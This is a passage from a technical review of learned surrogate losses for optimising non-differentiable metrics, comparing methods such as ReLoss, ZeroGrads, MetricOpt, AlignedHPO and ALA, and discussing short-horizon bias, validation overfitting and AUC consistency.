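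ReLoss did work alone when it was used to fine-tune a text recogniser under the conditions of the LS-ED experiments. The total edit distance over seven test sets was 2,587 before fine-tuning, 2,404 with LS-ED and 2,378 with ReLoss. The two surrogates' results differ by about 1%, but only LS-ED had to keep updating its surrogate.

The researchers also tried alternately updating ReLoss and the predictor. Accuracy rose slightly, from 94.57% to 94.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.15% to 74.18% on CIFAR-100, but the standard deviation between runs more than doubled on both datasets. They suggest that changes to the surrogate disturb the gradients, whereas a frozen surrogate always gives the same gradient for the same predictions and labels.

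### A surrogate can rank well and still mislead

A rank correlation averages over many comparisons, most of them between very different predictions. But each training step changes the predictor's outputs only slightly, so the surrogate must rank very similar predictions correctly.

Suppose we take ten batches from each of ten stages of training, and every batch from a later stage has a better metric value than every batch from an earlier one. If a surrogate puts the stages in the right order but reverses the ten batches within each stage, its rank correlation with the metric is still 98.0%, close to the 98.4% that ReLoss reached for accuracy. A predictor that followed this surrogate in small steps could make the metric worse from the start and never reach the next stage.

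Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, depends directly on the share of pairs in the right order. ReLoss scored 89.88% for accuracy and 69.00% for pose estimation. Ignoring ties, it therefore ordered about one pair in twenty wrongly for accuracy and more than one in seven for pose estimation. Tau does not measure how far apart the two items in each of those pairs were.

Gradient descent also follows the direction in which the surrogate falls fastest, even where the metric does not fall, rather than visiting predictions at random. An error that is rare in the fitting data can therefore matter a great deal during one predictor's training.

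The CIFAR-100 results show how loosely rank correlation and accuracy are connected:

| Loss | Rank correlation | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the metric's values | 91.71% | 73.88% |
| Cross-entropy | 95.66% | 73.61% |
| Fitted to the order, no gradient penalty | 98.31% | 73.03% |
| ReLoss (order and gradient penalty) | 98.40% | 74.15% |

In the first three rows, accuracy falls as rank correlation rises. The last two rows have almost the same correlation, but the gradient penalty adds 1.1 points of accuracy. Rank correlation is still informative, since *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* reports that surrogates with higher rank correlations produced better networks on CIFAR-10. But a surrogate that ranked well without control of its gradients did worse than cross-entropy.

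Fitting ranks does not remove the metric's flat steps either. If a metric takes two values equally often and tied values share their average rank, a smooth surrogate that orders every pair correctly has a rank correlation of only 87%, while an exact copy of the step has 100%. If all the metric's values are equal, the correlation is undefined and provides no direction for fitting the surrogate. ReLoss's slope comes more from varied training data and the gradient penalty than from ranking.

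### Smoothing the true loss and fitting it locally

*ZeroGrads* (Fischer and Ritschel, 2024) searches for settings, such as the position of a lamp, that make a graphics program reproduce a given image. The true loss is the mean squared difference between the rendered and given images. The program may be a black box. A small change to a setting may not change the image, so the loss can have flat stretches and jumps like those of F1.

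Their first step is to blur the true loss. If $\alpha$ stands for the settings and $\kappa$ for a narrow bell curve, the smoothed loss is

$$g(\alpha) = \int \kappa(\tau)\,\ell(\alpha-\tau)\,d\tau,$$

a weighted average of the true loss at nearby settings. They then fit a neural network $\hat{\ell}(\rho;\beta)$ to $g$ by minimising

$$\int \lambda(\rho,\alpha)\,\big(g(\rho)-\hat{\ell}(\rho;\beta)\big)^2\,d\rho.$$

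The weight $\lambda$ is a wider bell curve centred on the current $\alpha$, so errors far away hardly count.

We can apply exact smoothing to the staircase from the previous section, where the true loss is 1 below $\alpha = 1$, 0 up to 1.5 and 0.5 beyond. The smoothed curve has a single valley, so gradient descent has only one place to settle:

| Standard deviation of the blur | Slope at α = 0.8 | Lowest point of the smoothed loss | True loss there |
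|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.003 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.02 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.59 | 1.60 | 0.5 |

Smoothing gives the flat parts of the true loss a slope only if the blur is wide enough to reach a jump. A blur wider than about 0.42 moves the lowest point of the smoothed loss out of the true valley. The right width depends on where the jumps are, as with the straight line.

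Fischer and Ritschel estimate the integrals by sampling. At each iteration they draw a few settings near the current ones, shift each by a small random amount, run the graphics program and record the loss. They then take three gradient steps to fit the surrogate to the recorded losses, and move the settings one step down the surrogate's slope. Two samples per iteration were enough for most of the smaller problems, and the largest needed 20.

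The smoothing needs no extra runs because fitting noisy values by squared error gives their average, which here is the smoothed loss. Fitting by absolute difference, which Grabocka and colleagues use, would give the median. If 70% of the shifted samples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the average is 0.7 but the median is 1, so a flexible surrogate fitted to the median would reproduce a step.

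Each ablation removes one part of the method to measure what that part contributes. The table gives each ablated version's remaining error relative to that of the full method, measured when the full method has reduced its own error by 95%.

| Version | Rendering | Modelling | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No smoothing | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Samples from the whole range of settings | 12.3 | 613.4 | 22.4 |
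| Quadratic function instead of a network | 8.9 | 792.4 | 16.3 |

Fitting near the current settings matters far more than the explicit blur. Fischer and Ritschel were surprised at how little the blur added, and partly attribute this to the surrogate, which already smooths the loss when it fits scattered samples. The straight line with a half-width of 0.5 also got its slope from fitting scattered samples.

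The surrogate keeps its weights from one step to the next, so each new batch of samples changes it only a little. Its gradients varied much less in length than those of two methods that estimate the gradient from scratch at every step. This steadiness does not show that the gradients are correct.

The method failed on one task, which was to choose pieces of furniture and place them so that the rendering matched a photograph. It could choose the types alone, but when it also had to find the positions, it pushed objects out of the frame because this reduced the image error, and it could not recover. The paper also acknowledges that early samples are wasted while the randomly initialised network adapts to the loss, and that exact gradients usually work better where they exist.

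Fischer and Ritschel did not test their method on F1 or AUC. Their surrogate takes the adjustable parameters as input, so the A9A predictor would require a surrogate with over 15,000 inputs. A surrogate of that size is feasible, since they optimised all 35,152 weights of a small network, although that network only had to reproduce single images of handwritten digits. The bigger problem is that the surrogate has to learn both the metric and how scores depend on the predictor's parameters, even though backpropagation can compute that second relationship exactly.

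### Learning how the metric depends on a few known losses

The adaptive-surrogate method of Jiang and colleagues reduces what there is to learn. With $s_1,\dots,s_K$ for the hand-made losses, it treats the true loss as an unknown function of them:

$$\ell(\alpha) = \psi\big(s_1(\alpha),\dots,s_K(\alpha)\big) + \epsilon(\alpha).$$

The function $\psi$ never decreases when one of the losses rises. The slack $\epsilon$ is the part of the true loss not captured by the $K$ losses. A predictor may have thousands of parameters, but the method only needs the slope of $\psi$ in $K$ directions. In the classification experiments, $K$ was two or four.

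Each round begins by estimating that slope. The program randomly perturbs the predictor's parameters many times and records the changes in the $K$ hand-made losses and in the true loss. An ordinary least-squares fit then gives the effect of each hand-made loss on the true loss. Because the perturbations have a finite size, they can cross jumps that a derivative would miss.

The program next sets a target for each loss. Suppose the hinge losses are 0.9 on the positives and 0.5 on the negatives, and the estimated slopes are 0.4 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the targets are 0.7 and 0.45. The program then looks for parameters that meet them by minimising

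$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; s_k(\alpha)-\text{target}_k\big)^2.$$

If each $s_k$ is convex in the parameters, as the hinge loss is for a linear model, this sum is convex too, so local minima are not a problem. The gradients come from the hand-made losses, and the metric only determines how much each loss should fall.

The sum penalises a loss for being above its target but not for being below it. If noise gives one slope the wrong sign, the target for that loss rises above its current value, so the sum stops penalising the loss but does not reward increasing it. A neural surrogate with a slope of the wrong sign, by contrast, would move the predictor in the wrong direction.

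Jiang and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee. Let $\kappa$ bound the expected squared error of the slope estimates, and let $T$ be the number of rounds. Then the smallest expected squared gradient of $\psi(s(\alpha))$ over the rounds is at most

$$C\left(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\kappa} + \sqrt{L}\,\kappa^{1/4}\right),$$

where $L$ bounds the slope of $\psi$, $\beta$ here bounds how fast that slope changes, and $C$ depends on the hand-made losses. The proof requires $\psi$ to be smooth, the hand-made losses to be smooth and bounded, and the search for parameters to be nearly exact. The estimate of the slopes also needs losses that do not always rise and fall together, since their effects would then be impossible to separate.

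Training for more rounds shrinks only the part of the bound that contains $T$. The parts with $\kappa$ remain, and $\kappa$ depends on the slack, so poorly chosen losses limit the result however long training runs. The guarantee is also for a stationary point of $\psi(s(\alpha))$, which may not be its minimum. To extend it to the true loss, Jiang and colleagues require the slack to change at a bounded rate. F1 on a finite dataset breaks this condition because it jumps while $\psi(s(\alpha))$ is continuous, so the slack must contain every jump. Most of the experiments use the hinge loss, which has a kink and so is not smooth. An extension covers a non-smooth $\psi$ by adding a second random perturbation, but it still assumes smooth hand-made losses.

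The experiments used linear models and 250 rounds of 1,000 perturbations each. The method was most useful when the training data differed from the data used to measure the metric. On four datasets, Jiang and colleagues corrupted the features of one group in the training set and kept a small clean validation set for measuring the metric, the average F1 of two groups. Their method did best at most noise levels. With clean data, it performed about as well as methods that use the formula for F1.

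On a breast-cancer dataset, the target was precision at the threshold where precision equals recall. The method scored 0.546 on the training data, compared with 0.480 for logistic regression, but its lead shrank on the test data, where the scores were 0.480 and 0.472. Fitting a metric closely can evidently also mean fitting noise in the training sample.

### Adding a learned value function to a given loss

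Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *MetricOpt*, start with a predictor that has already trained on an ordinary loss. They freeze its weights and fine-tune only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies how the network processes its input. The adapters have between 16 and 256 parameters. A network called the value function takes the adapter's parameters $\phi$ and estimates the metric, expressed so that lower is better. The stated objective is

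$$\min_{\phi}\; \lambda\,\mathcal{M}(\phi) + \ell_{\text{ord}}(\phi),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the metric and $\ell_{\text{ord}}$ the ordinary loss.

To train the value function, they fine-tune the adapter many times from different random starts. On CIFAR-10 each run has 200 steps, and the program measures the metric at only ten of them. A statistical model fills in the other steps and estimates how uncertain each filled-in value $\hat{m}_t$ is. With $V$ for the value function and $\sigma_t$ for the uncertainty at step $t$, the main fitting objective is the weighted average

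$$\frac{\sum_t |V(\phi_t)-\hat{m}_t|/\sigma_t}{\sum_t 1/\sigma_t}.$$

Uncertain values therefore count for less. An additional term makes the network's internal features similar for adapters with similar metric values and different for adapters with clearly different ones. This term reduced the prediction error on CIFAR-10 from 0.052 to 0.023. Huang and colleagues found that a smaller prediction error went with a better final metric, so a closer fit did help in this setting.

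The value function then stays fixed while it guides a new fine-tuning run. The default method does not add its derivative to that of the ordinary loss. It draws a few small random changes $\delta_i$ to the adapter, favouring the directions of recent gradients of the ordinary loss, and compares the value function on either side:

$$u = \frac{1}{s^2P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\delta_i\,\big[V(\phi+\delta_i)-V(\phi-\delta_i)\big].$$

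Here $P = 3$ is the number of changes and $s$ sets their size. The adapter then moves in the direction $-u$. The ordinary loss influences where the method searches, and the value function determines the direction of the step.

Comparing two separate points gives some protection against misleading slopes. The ripple in the previous section could reverse the slope of the fitted line, but it changes a slope estimated between points 0.2 apart by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse a slope of −1.26. Errors that extend over a wider range would still mislead the search.

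On CIFAR-10 the error rate fell from 7.51% to 6.63%. Fine-tuning the same adapter on cross-entropy, measuring the metric at every step and keeping the best version, gave 7.19%. Extra training and choosing the best stopping point therefore do not account for the whole gain. The area under the precision–recall curve rose from 84.6% to 95.7%, and to 96.6% when a loss designed for that metric replaced cross-entropy. Guiding the search by the metric alone gave almost the same error rate but took more than five times as long.

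In 2021, a MetricOpt value function trained on CIFAR-10 also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 73.5% to 74.4%. One trained on ImageNet itself reached 74.9%. MetricOpt was compared the same year with the method of Grabocka and colleagues on two datasets and three metrics. It did better in five of the six cases and slightly worse on the Jaccard index for CoverType, but it had the advantage of starting from a trained predictor.

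The approach depends on the adapter being small. Huang and colleagues failed to learn a value function for an entire final layer, and a few hundred steps on an adapter cannot replace full training. The value function is also trained on runs that mostly followed the ordinary loss, and is then used to move the adapter away from such runs. If the adapter moved far enough from them, the value function's estimates would become unreliable, as with any frozen surrogate, but short fine-tuning runs limit that risk.

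### How the four methods compare

| Method | What it fits | Where | How often it refits | Cause of conflict it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLoss | The order of the metric's values | Random outputs and saved checkpoints | Never, once training starts | A surrogate that changes during training, and a narrow fitted region |
| ZeroGrads | The smoothed true loss | Around the current parameters | At every step | Flat stretches, and leaving the fitted region |
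| Adaptive surrogates | The effect of a few known losses on the metric | Around the current parameters | In every round | Flat stretches and misleading gradients |
| MetricOpt | The metric as a function of a small adapter | Along earlier fine-tuning runs | Never during a new run | A surrogate that changes during training |

Freezing the surrogate prevents the two sets of updates from interfering with each other, but the surrogate has to be accurate for every predictor that training may reach. ReLoss and MetricOpt make this easier by keeping the ordinary loss in training, and MetricOpt also restricts the predictor to a few parameters. Local refitting only requires accuracy near the current predictor, but it needs new measurements of the metric throughout training. These are quick for F1 on a batch, but some metrics take minutes to compute each time.

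Ranking alone does not make the gradients reliable, as the results without the gradient penalty show. The adaptive-surrogate method protects its gradients most directly, because they come from losses already known to be sensible. However, a person has to choose those losses for each kind of metric, which partly defeats the original purpose. For a metric like edit distance, which has no obvious set of component losses, a neural surrogate with controlled gradients is easier to apply. That control can be too strict, as it was with the cap on steepness that Quarenghi and colleagues used.

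The published scores are not enough to rank the four methods, because no paper tests its method against any of the other three. Even where two papers use the same data, their networks differ. On CIFAR-10, ReLoss trained a 56-layer network from scratch, while MetricOpt fine-tuned a 32-layer one. ReLoss gained 0.25 points of accuracy and MetricOpt gained 0.88, but the 32-layer network had more errors left to correct.

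## What changes when the loss is judged by the model it produces?

Every surrogate so far had to learn something about the metric, such as its values or their order. Another way to choose a loss is to train a predictor on it and measure how well that predictor does. This swaps the two levels of the bilevel problem. The predictor trains at the inner level, and the outer level picks the loss parameters $\beta$:

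$$\min_{\beta}\; M\big(\alpha^*(\beta)\big), \qquad \alpha^*(\beta) = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \hat{\ell}(\alpha,\beta).$$

Here $M$ is the true loss on a validation set, which is not used to train the predictor, and $\hat{\ell}$ is the learned loss on the training data.

The learned loss no longer has to resemble the metric. In the staircase example, the true loss is 0 only when $\alpha$ lies between 1 and 1.5. If the learned loss is $(\alpha-\beta)^2$ with $\beta = 1.25$, gradient descent takes $\alpha$ to 1.25, where the true loss is 0. On the way, at $\alpha = 0.8$, the learned loss is 0.2 and the true loss is 1, but this error doesn't change the final $\alpha$. Adding 100 to the learned loss wouldn't change it either.

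### What the swap removes and what it brings in

$M$ depends on $\beta$ only through the predictor that the learned loss's gradients produce, so matching the metric's values no longer makes up for bad gradients. The learned loss also doesn't have to be flat where the metric is flat.

The metric is also flat at the outer level, though. In the example, the predictor always ends at $\alpha = \beta$, so $M$ is the same step function as before, but of $\beta$. If $\beta$ starts at 0.8, a small change leaves $M$ at 1. The outer level therefore needs its own method for updating $\beta$ without a useful gradient from the metric.

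Judging the loss by the model it produces also requires the indirect term of the hypergradient, which Algorithm 1 leaves out. $M$ does not contain $\beta$ directly, so the direct term is zero and only the indirect term remains. Computing it exactly means working out how a change to the loss would alter a whole training run. Practical methods estimate this effect over only a few training steps and adjust the loss while a single predictor trains, so the predictor's objective still changes during training.

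### One step of lookahead

Karpukhin and Savchenko (2026), in *AlignedHPO*, look ahead by one training step. Let $g_0 = \nabla_\alpha\hat{\ell}(\alpha,\beta)$ be the current training gradient. If the loss parameters change by a small amount $s$, the training gradient becomes approximately

$$g(s) \approx g_0 + Gs, \qquad G = \frac{\partial^2 \hat{\ell}}{\partial\alpha\,\partial\beta}.$$

The matrix $G$ has one column for each loss parameter, which gives the change in the training gradient when that parameter rises. The predictor then takes a step of size $\eta$ to $\alpha^+ = \alpha - \eta\,g(s)$. If $v$ is the gradient of a differentiable validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ with respect to $\alpha$, then to first order

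$$L_{\text{val}}(\alpha^+) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\alpha) - \eta\,v^\top g_0 - \eta\,v^\top G s.$$

Only the last term contains $s$, and its gradient is $-\eta\,G^\top v$. Going downhill therefore means

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta_\beta\,G^\top v,$$

where $\eta_\beta$ absorbs the factor $\eta$.

For a ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, and 1,000 loss parameters, $G$ would have about 25 billion entries. The program computes $G^\top v$ without building $G$. This product is the rate at which $\nabla_\beta\hat{\ell}$ changes as $\alpha$ moves in the direction $v$, so one additional forward-mode pass, which carries derivatives along with the ordinary computation, gives it for all the loss parameters at once.

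On this network the calculation took 81.4 ms, against 974.4 ms for implicit differentiation, which approximates the inverse-matrix formula for the response of an inner solution. Peak extra memory was 44% lower. The twelvefold difference in time is partly because the two methods estimate different things, since implicit differentiation estimates how a nearly trained predictor would respond and AlignedHPO estimates how the next step would. An ordinary backward-mode calculation of the same one-step gradient took 162.3 ms, so the technique alone makes the calculation twice as fast.

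### Longer gradients or better directions

The update raises $v^\top g$, which grows when the training gradient turns towards $v$ but also when it simply gets longer. Suppose the training loss is a weighted sum of two parts, both with weight 1, whose gradients are $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Then $g_0 = (3,4)$. If $v = (4,3)$, the update is

$$G^\top v = (3\cdot 4,\; 4\cdot 3) = (12,\,12).$$

Both weights rise equally, so the training gradient keeps the same direction and only the step size grows, as it would with a higher learning rate.

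Karpukhin and Savchenko therefore also try the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $g$, which does not depend on length. Its gradient at $s = 0$ is

$$\frac{G^\top}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\left[\,v - \frac{v^\top g_0}{\lVert g_0\rVert^2}\,g_0\right].$$

The bracket is $v$ without its component along the training gradient. In the example, the bracket equals $(1.12, -0.84)$, so the update is proportional to $(3.36, -3.36)$, which raises the first weight and lowers the second. Setting them to 1.1 and 0.9 raises the cosine from 0.96 to 0.98, whereas setting both to 1.1 leaves it at 0.96.

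The correction has a drawback when the gradients come from small batches. The validation and training gradients often have little in common, and their agreement varies from batch to batch. The columns of $G$, however, tend to resemble $g_0$ because both come from the same training batch. The subtracted term can then dominate, and the loss parameters move mainly to suppress what the predictor would have learned from the current batch. Karpukhin and Savchenko call this the "unlearning effect". To reduce it, they replace $g_0$ in the bracket with a running average of recent training gradients. The result is no longer the exact gradient of the cosine, but it is less sensitive to the noise in a single batch.

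### What AlignedHPO achieved

In the toy example, a classifier trains on cross-entropy with a weight $p$, initially 0.5, on the positive class. The validation loss uses a weight of 0.8, so the right value of $p$ is known. AlignedHPO moved $p$ close to 0.8 and lowered the validation loss to about 0.20, the same as training with 0.8 from the start. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, the validation loss levelled off at about 0.26. This shows that the one-step gradient can find a good setting, but the validation loss was smooth, so the example did not test the difficulty of a stepwise metric.

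For AUC, the outer objective is the hand-made pairwise sigmoid, which now selects the loss parameters instead of training the predictor directly. This may leave less room to exploit the sigmoid's errors, since a few dozen or a few hundred loss parameters allow less freedom than millions of weights. But the trade-off over steepness remains. The classification tests used temperatures of 0.01 and 0.001, and in the earlier five-score example 0.01 already left the misordered pair with almost no slope. A validation batch contains many pairs, some of them probably close to a tie, which would explain why the gradient was still usable.

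Those tests used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The learned loss was a generalised focal loss, which is cross-entropy with a weight and an exponent for each class. The exponent reduces the influence of examples the predictor already gets right. The loss therefore has 20 parameters for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

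| Training loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.33% | 39.92% |
| Focal loss, fixed | 72.39% | 39.83% |
| Learned, implicit differentiation | 74.53% | 40.48% |
| Learned, AlignedHPO with $v^\top g$ | 74.79% | 40.65% |
| Learned, AlignedHPO with cosine | 74.41% | 42.00% |

The one-step gradient did at least as well here as the one that needs more computation, although the margins on CIFAR-10 are small and the table doesn't report variation between runs. The comparison with the fixed losses is less informative, because the adaptive methods could learn from a balanced validation set while the fixed losses had only the imbalanced training data. A fairer comparison would be with class weights set by hand, or with a predictor trained directly on the sigmoid surrogate, but the paper tests neither. The learned parameters made sense only in part, since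 the weight of the most common class fell, as hoped, but the weight of the rarest class barely changed.

Results were worse on face recognition. The training loss, ArcFace, trains a network to tell the people in its training photographs apart by a set margin, and AlignedHPO tuned the margin and a scale factor. In the test, the network has to judge whether two photographs show the same person, using people who did not appear in training. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks, with the $v^\top g$ version tuned on each in turn.

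| Loss tuned on | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed ArcFace) | 97.68% | 86.37% | 87.34% |
| LFW | 97.15% | 84.33% | 86.63% |
| AgeDB-30 | 96.98% | 85.87% | 79.44% |
| CFP-FP | 96.68% | 82.45% | 89.26% |

On each of LFW and AgeDB-30, the fixed loss beat even the version tuned on that benchmark. Karpukhin and Savchenko suggest that the mismatch between the AUC surrogate and accuracy may partly explain this.

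### A reward in place of a gradient

*Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2019), published two years before MetricOpt, uses no outer surrogate. Its method, ALA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. A small network, the controller, receives recent validation statistics and the current loss parameters. For each parameter, it chooses to add 0.1, subtract 0.1 or leave it unchanged. The predictor then trains for 200 steps on the new loss, and the program measures the metric on the validation set. The reward is $+1$ if the metric improved and $-1$ if it got worse, regardless of how much.

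With $\omega$ for the controller's parameters and $\pi_\omega(a\,|\,z)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $z$, the update after each trial is

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + c\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(a\,|\,z),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ a running average of earlier rewards and $c$ a step size. If the average has been 0.2, an action that earns $+1$ becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.8, and one that earns $-1$ becomes less likely, with a weight of 1.2. The metric enters only as a number, so its missing derivative does not matter.

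For classification, the loss parameters form a matrix with an entry for each pair of classes. A positive entry rewards the predictor for giving some probability to the wrong class of the pair, and a negative one penalises it. The controller tended to merge similar classes early in training and separate them later. The early loss is wrong as an estimate of the error rate because it rewards some mistakes, so an objective that fitted the loss to the error rate would have ruled it out.

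On CIFAR-10, the error of a 32-layer network fell from 7.51% with cross-entropy to 6.79%, averaged over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.07. The 6.79% came from a controller that learned from ten predictors training in parallel, and with a single predictor the error was 6.85%. An older method that adapts the same kind of loss but minimises a differentiable stand-in for the metric reached 6.95%, so removing the stand-in lowered the error by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Random perturbations of the matrix raised the error to 8.23%, so not just any variation in the loss helps.

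Using the area under the precision–recall curve as the reward raised that measure from 84.6% to 94.9%. A hand-made loss for the same metric reached 94.2%, so most of this gain did not require a learned loss. A controller trained on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on ImageNet from 73.5% to 74.3%, and one trained on ImageNet itself reached 74.6%. Training a single predictor with its controller often took 20% to 50% longer than ordinary training.

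### Losses that help now and harm later

Both methods choose a loss by its effect over one training step or a few hundred, although the aim is a good predictor at the end of training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studies how such short horizons affect the choice of learning rate.

Suppose a loss has one steep, noisy direction and another that is a hundred times flatter. At a learning rate of 1, noise keeps the steep part of the loss at 0.5, while the flat part starts at 1 and shrinks by about 2% per step. At a rate of 0.1, the steep part soon falls below 0.5, but the flat part shrinks by only 0.2% per step.

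| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 throughout | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| 1, then 0.1 for the last 10 steps | – | 0.09 |

Anyone who compares the two rates after ten steps will pick 0.1. Repeating the comparison every ten steps will keep progress slow, because the quick gain from reducing the noise hides the slow gain along the shallow direction.

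Wu and colleagues found the same in a problem with 1,000 dimensions. A schedule optimised for the loss after 250 steps reached a loss of 4.25, a well-chosen constant rate reached 42.19, and a schedule that chose the best rate for each next step reached 63.86. The bias arises only when there is both noise and unequal curvature. In their setting without noise, the one-step choices were optimal. On handwritten digits, the training loss after 20,000 steps was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule tuned over 100 steps than with one tuned over all 20,000.

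A learned loss can also have this problem, because multiplying the loss by a constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate under plain gradient descent. But AlignedHPO may err in the opposite direction. Its first-order formula leaves out the harm done by noise and overshooting, so a longer step always scores better if it points roughly the right way. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues removed the noise from the lookahead by using one batch throughout, the chosen learning rates became very large and training became unstable. ArcFace's scale factor strongly affects the length of the gradient, so Karpukhin and Savchenko normalise its gradients to keep the effective learning rate steady.

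Researchers disagree about how far the bias extends beyond learning rates. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (2023) describes it as severe in methods that choose a loss after a partial training run, often of 1,000 steps or fewer, and then keep it fixed. These methods select losses that perform well early in training but often poorly at the end. The paper's remedy is to adapt the loss throughout training, but that alone cannot be a complete solution, because Wu and colleagues also adapted the learning rate during training, with a lookahead of five steps, and progress still became very slow.

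*Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) argues that researchers have observed the bias much more often in settings that control the optimiser than in settings that change which solution is best. Loss parameters include both kinds. A scale factor changes the speed of training, while a class weight changes where training ends up, so the bias should affect the scale factor more. ALA's results fit this reading, since longer episodes for the controller brought little benefit, although even those covered only part of a training run.

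*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) shows that differentiating through every step of a long optimisation run can give a poor derivative, and that leaving out the early steps improves it. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) works with short segments of a long run, using an estimator designed to avoid the bias of cutting the run short. It also lengthens the horizon as training proceeds, though doing so too aggressively risks instability, according to the paper.

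### Fitting the validation set

A validation set that guides the loss becomes a kind of training set, so the score on it is no longer an independent check. ALA used 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for validation and reported errors on separate test images, so its gains are not just a good fit to the validation data. Test error also fell more when the reward was the validation metric than when it was the training metric.

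The face-recognition results are harder to trust in this respect. Karpukhin and Savchenko do not describe separating the pairs of photographs used for tuning from those used for scoring, so the gain of 1.9 points on CFP-FP may include some overfitting. Tuning on CFP-FP also lowered the score on AgeDB-30 by 3.9 points, and tuning on AgeDB-30 lowered the score on CFP-FP by 7.9 points. Only two quantities were tuned, so having few parameters does not guarantee that a loss will transfer.

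Meng and Pei (2026), in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, argue that a loss learned on real data can absorb the biases of one dataset. They train theirs on artificial predictions and labels, and require only that the loss be higher when the correct class has a lower probability. A 32-layer network trained with this loss reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.5% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also meets their requirement, so the gain must come from the shape of the loss rather than the ordering.

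### When longer training ruins the weights

Weights on individual training examples are also loss parameters, and when there are thousands of them, the outer objective can become a problem. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) studies weights used to select training examples for a language model. It starts from ScaleBiO, which replaces the bilevel problem with an approximation that needs less compute. ScaleBiO trains two models, one on the training data alone and one on both the training and validation data. Let $\Delta_i$ be the first model's loss on example $i$ minus the second's. A large $\Delta_i$ suggests that the example resembles the validation data.

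With weights $w_i$ that sum to $S$, and shares $p_i = w_i/S$, the objective for the weights and its gradient are

$$-\sum_i p_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad -\frac{\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}}{S}, \qquad \text{where } \bar{\Delta} = \sum_j p_j\Delta_j.$$

A weight rises only if its example's gap is above the weighted average, and that average rises as the examples with the largest gaps gain weight. With three examples whose gaps are 3, 2 and 0, equal weights give an average of 1.67, so the first two weights rise. Once the weights reach 70%, 25% and 5%, the average is 2.6, and the second weight falls even though its example is as useful as before.

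For fixed models, the objective is linear in the shares, so its minimum puts all the weight on the single example with the largest gap. Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent on independent weights converges to this solution. It would not solve the original bilevel problem, because a model retrained on one example would do badly on the validation set, and the objective ignores this effect when the models are held fixed. Letting the models respond was not enough in practice, since most weights also shrank towards zero when ScaleBiO trained the models and weights together.

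In the experiment, a small network predicted a weight for each example in a mixture of 2,575 school maths problems and 1,125 unsafe examples, using validation data that paired harmful requests with refusals. The researchers classed the 1,125 lowest-weighted examples as unsafe, which would be right about 30% of the time if the weights were random. Under ScaleBiO's objective, accuracy rose at first and then fell to about 60%, even on the examples used for training. Stopping early would help, but someone would have to work out when to stop.

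The remedy is to drop the outer objective for the weights and train the network to predict each $\Delta_i$ by squared error. Accuracy then reached 98.6% on the training examples and 98.0% on new ones. This method again fits values, but it avoids the problems of a fitted surrogate because no predictor is trained by following the network's gradient. The network only has to rank examples, and its targets stay fixed.

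The difference also showed when the researchers added features that identified unsafe examples in the training data but indicated the opposite in new data. Under ScaleBiO, accuracy on new examples fell from 79% a fifth of the way through training to 32%, about the level of guessing, four fifths of the way through. With value matching, it rose from 79% to 85%.

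## Do learned surrogates beat simpler ways of optimising the metric?

A learned loss needs extra computation and repeated measurements of the metric, so it is worth using only if it produces a better predictor than simpler methods. For AUC, the simpler method minimises one of several well-understood smooth losses. For F1, it estimates each example's probability of being positive and then chooses a threshold. Researchers have proved that both methods approach the best possible score with enough data and a flexible enough model. Grabocka and colleagues have no comparable proof for their learned surrogate, but it won most of its comparisons in 2019, most clearly on AUC. Their experiments do not show that joint training was the reason.

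### What consistency guarantees

The proofs establish a property called consistency. Let $R(f)$ be the expected true loss of a scoring function $f$ over the whole population, and $R_\phi(f)$ its expected surrogate loss. Stars mark the lowest values that any function could reach. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, call a surrogate consistent with AUC if, for every data distribution and every sequence of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$,

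$$R_\phi(f_n) \to R_\phi^* \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(f_n) \to R^*.$$

Minimising a consistent surrogate therefore also minimises the true loss. The definition does not cover how much data this takes or whether gradient descent reaches the minimum. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) add in *Beyond Surrogates* that two metrics can share a consistent loss and still disagree during training. For example, a recommender can raise its AUC by better ordering the items far down its list while its top results get worse.

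Ordinary cross-entropy is consistent with AUC. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that an example with input $x$ is positive. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals $\eta(x)$, and ranking examples by $\eta(x)$ maximises AUC. Gao and Zhou prove that the exponential loss that AdaBoost minimises is also consistent with AUC. In the limit of unlimited data, maximising AUC therefore does not require a loss that compares pairs.

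### Why the pairwise hinge fails for AUC

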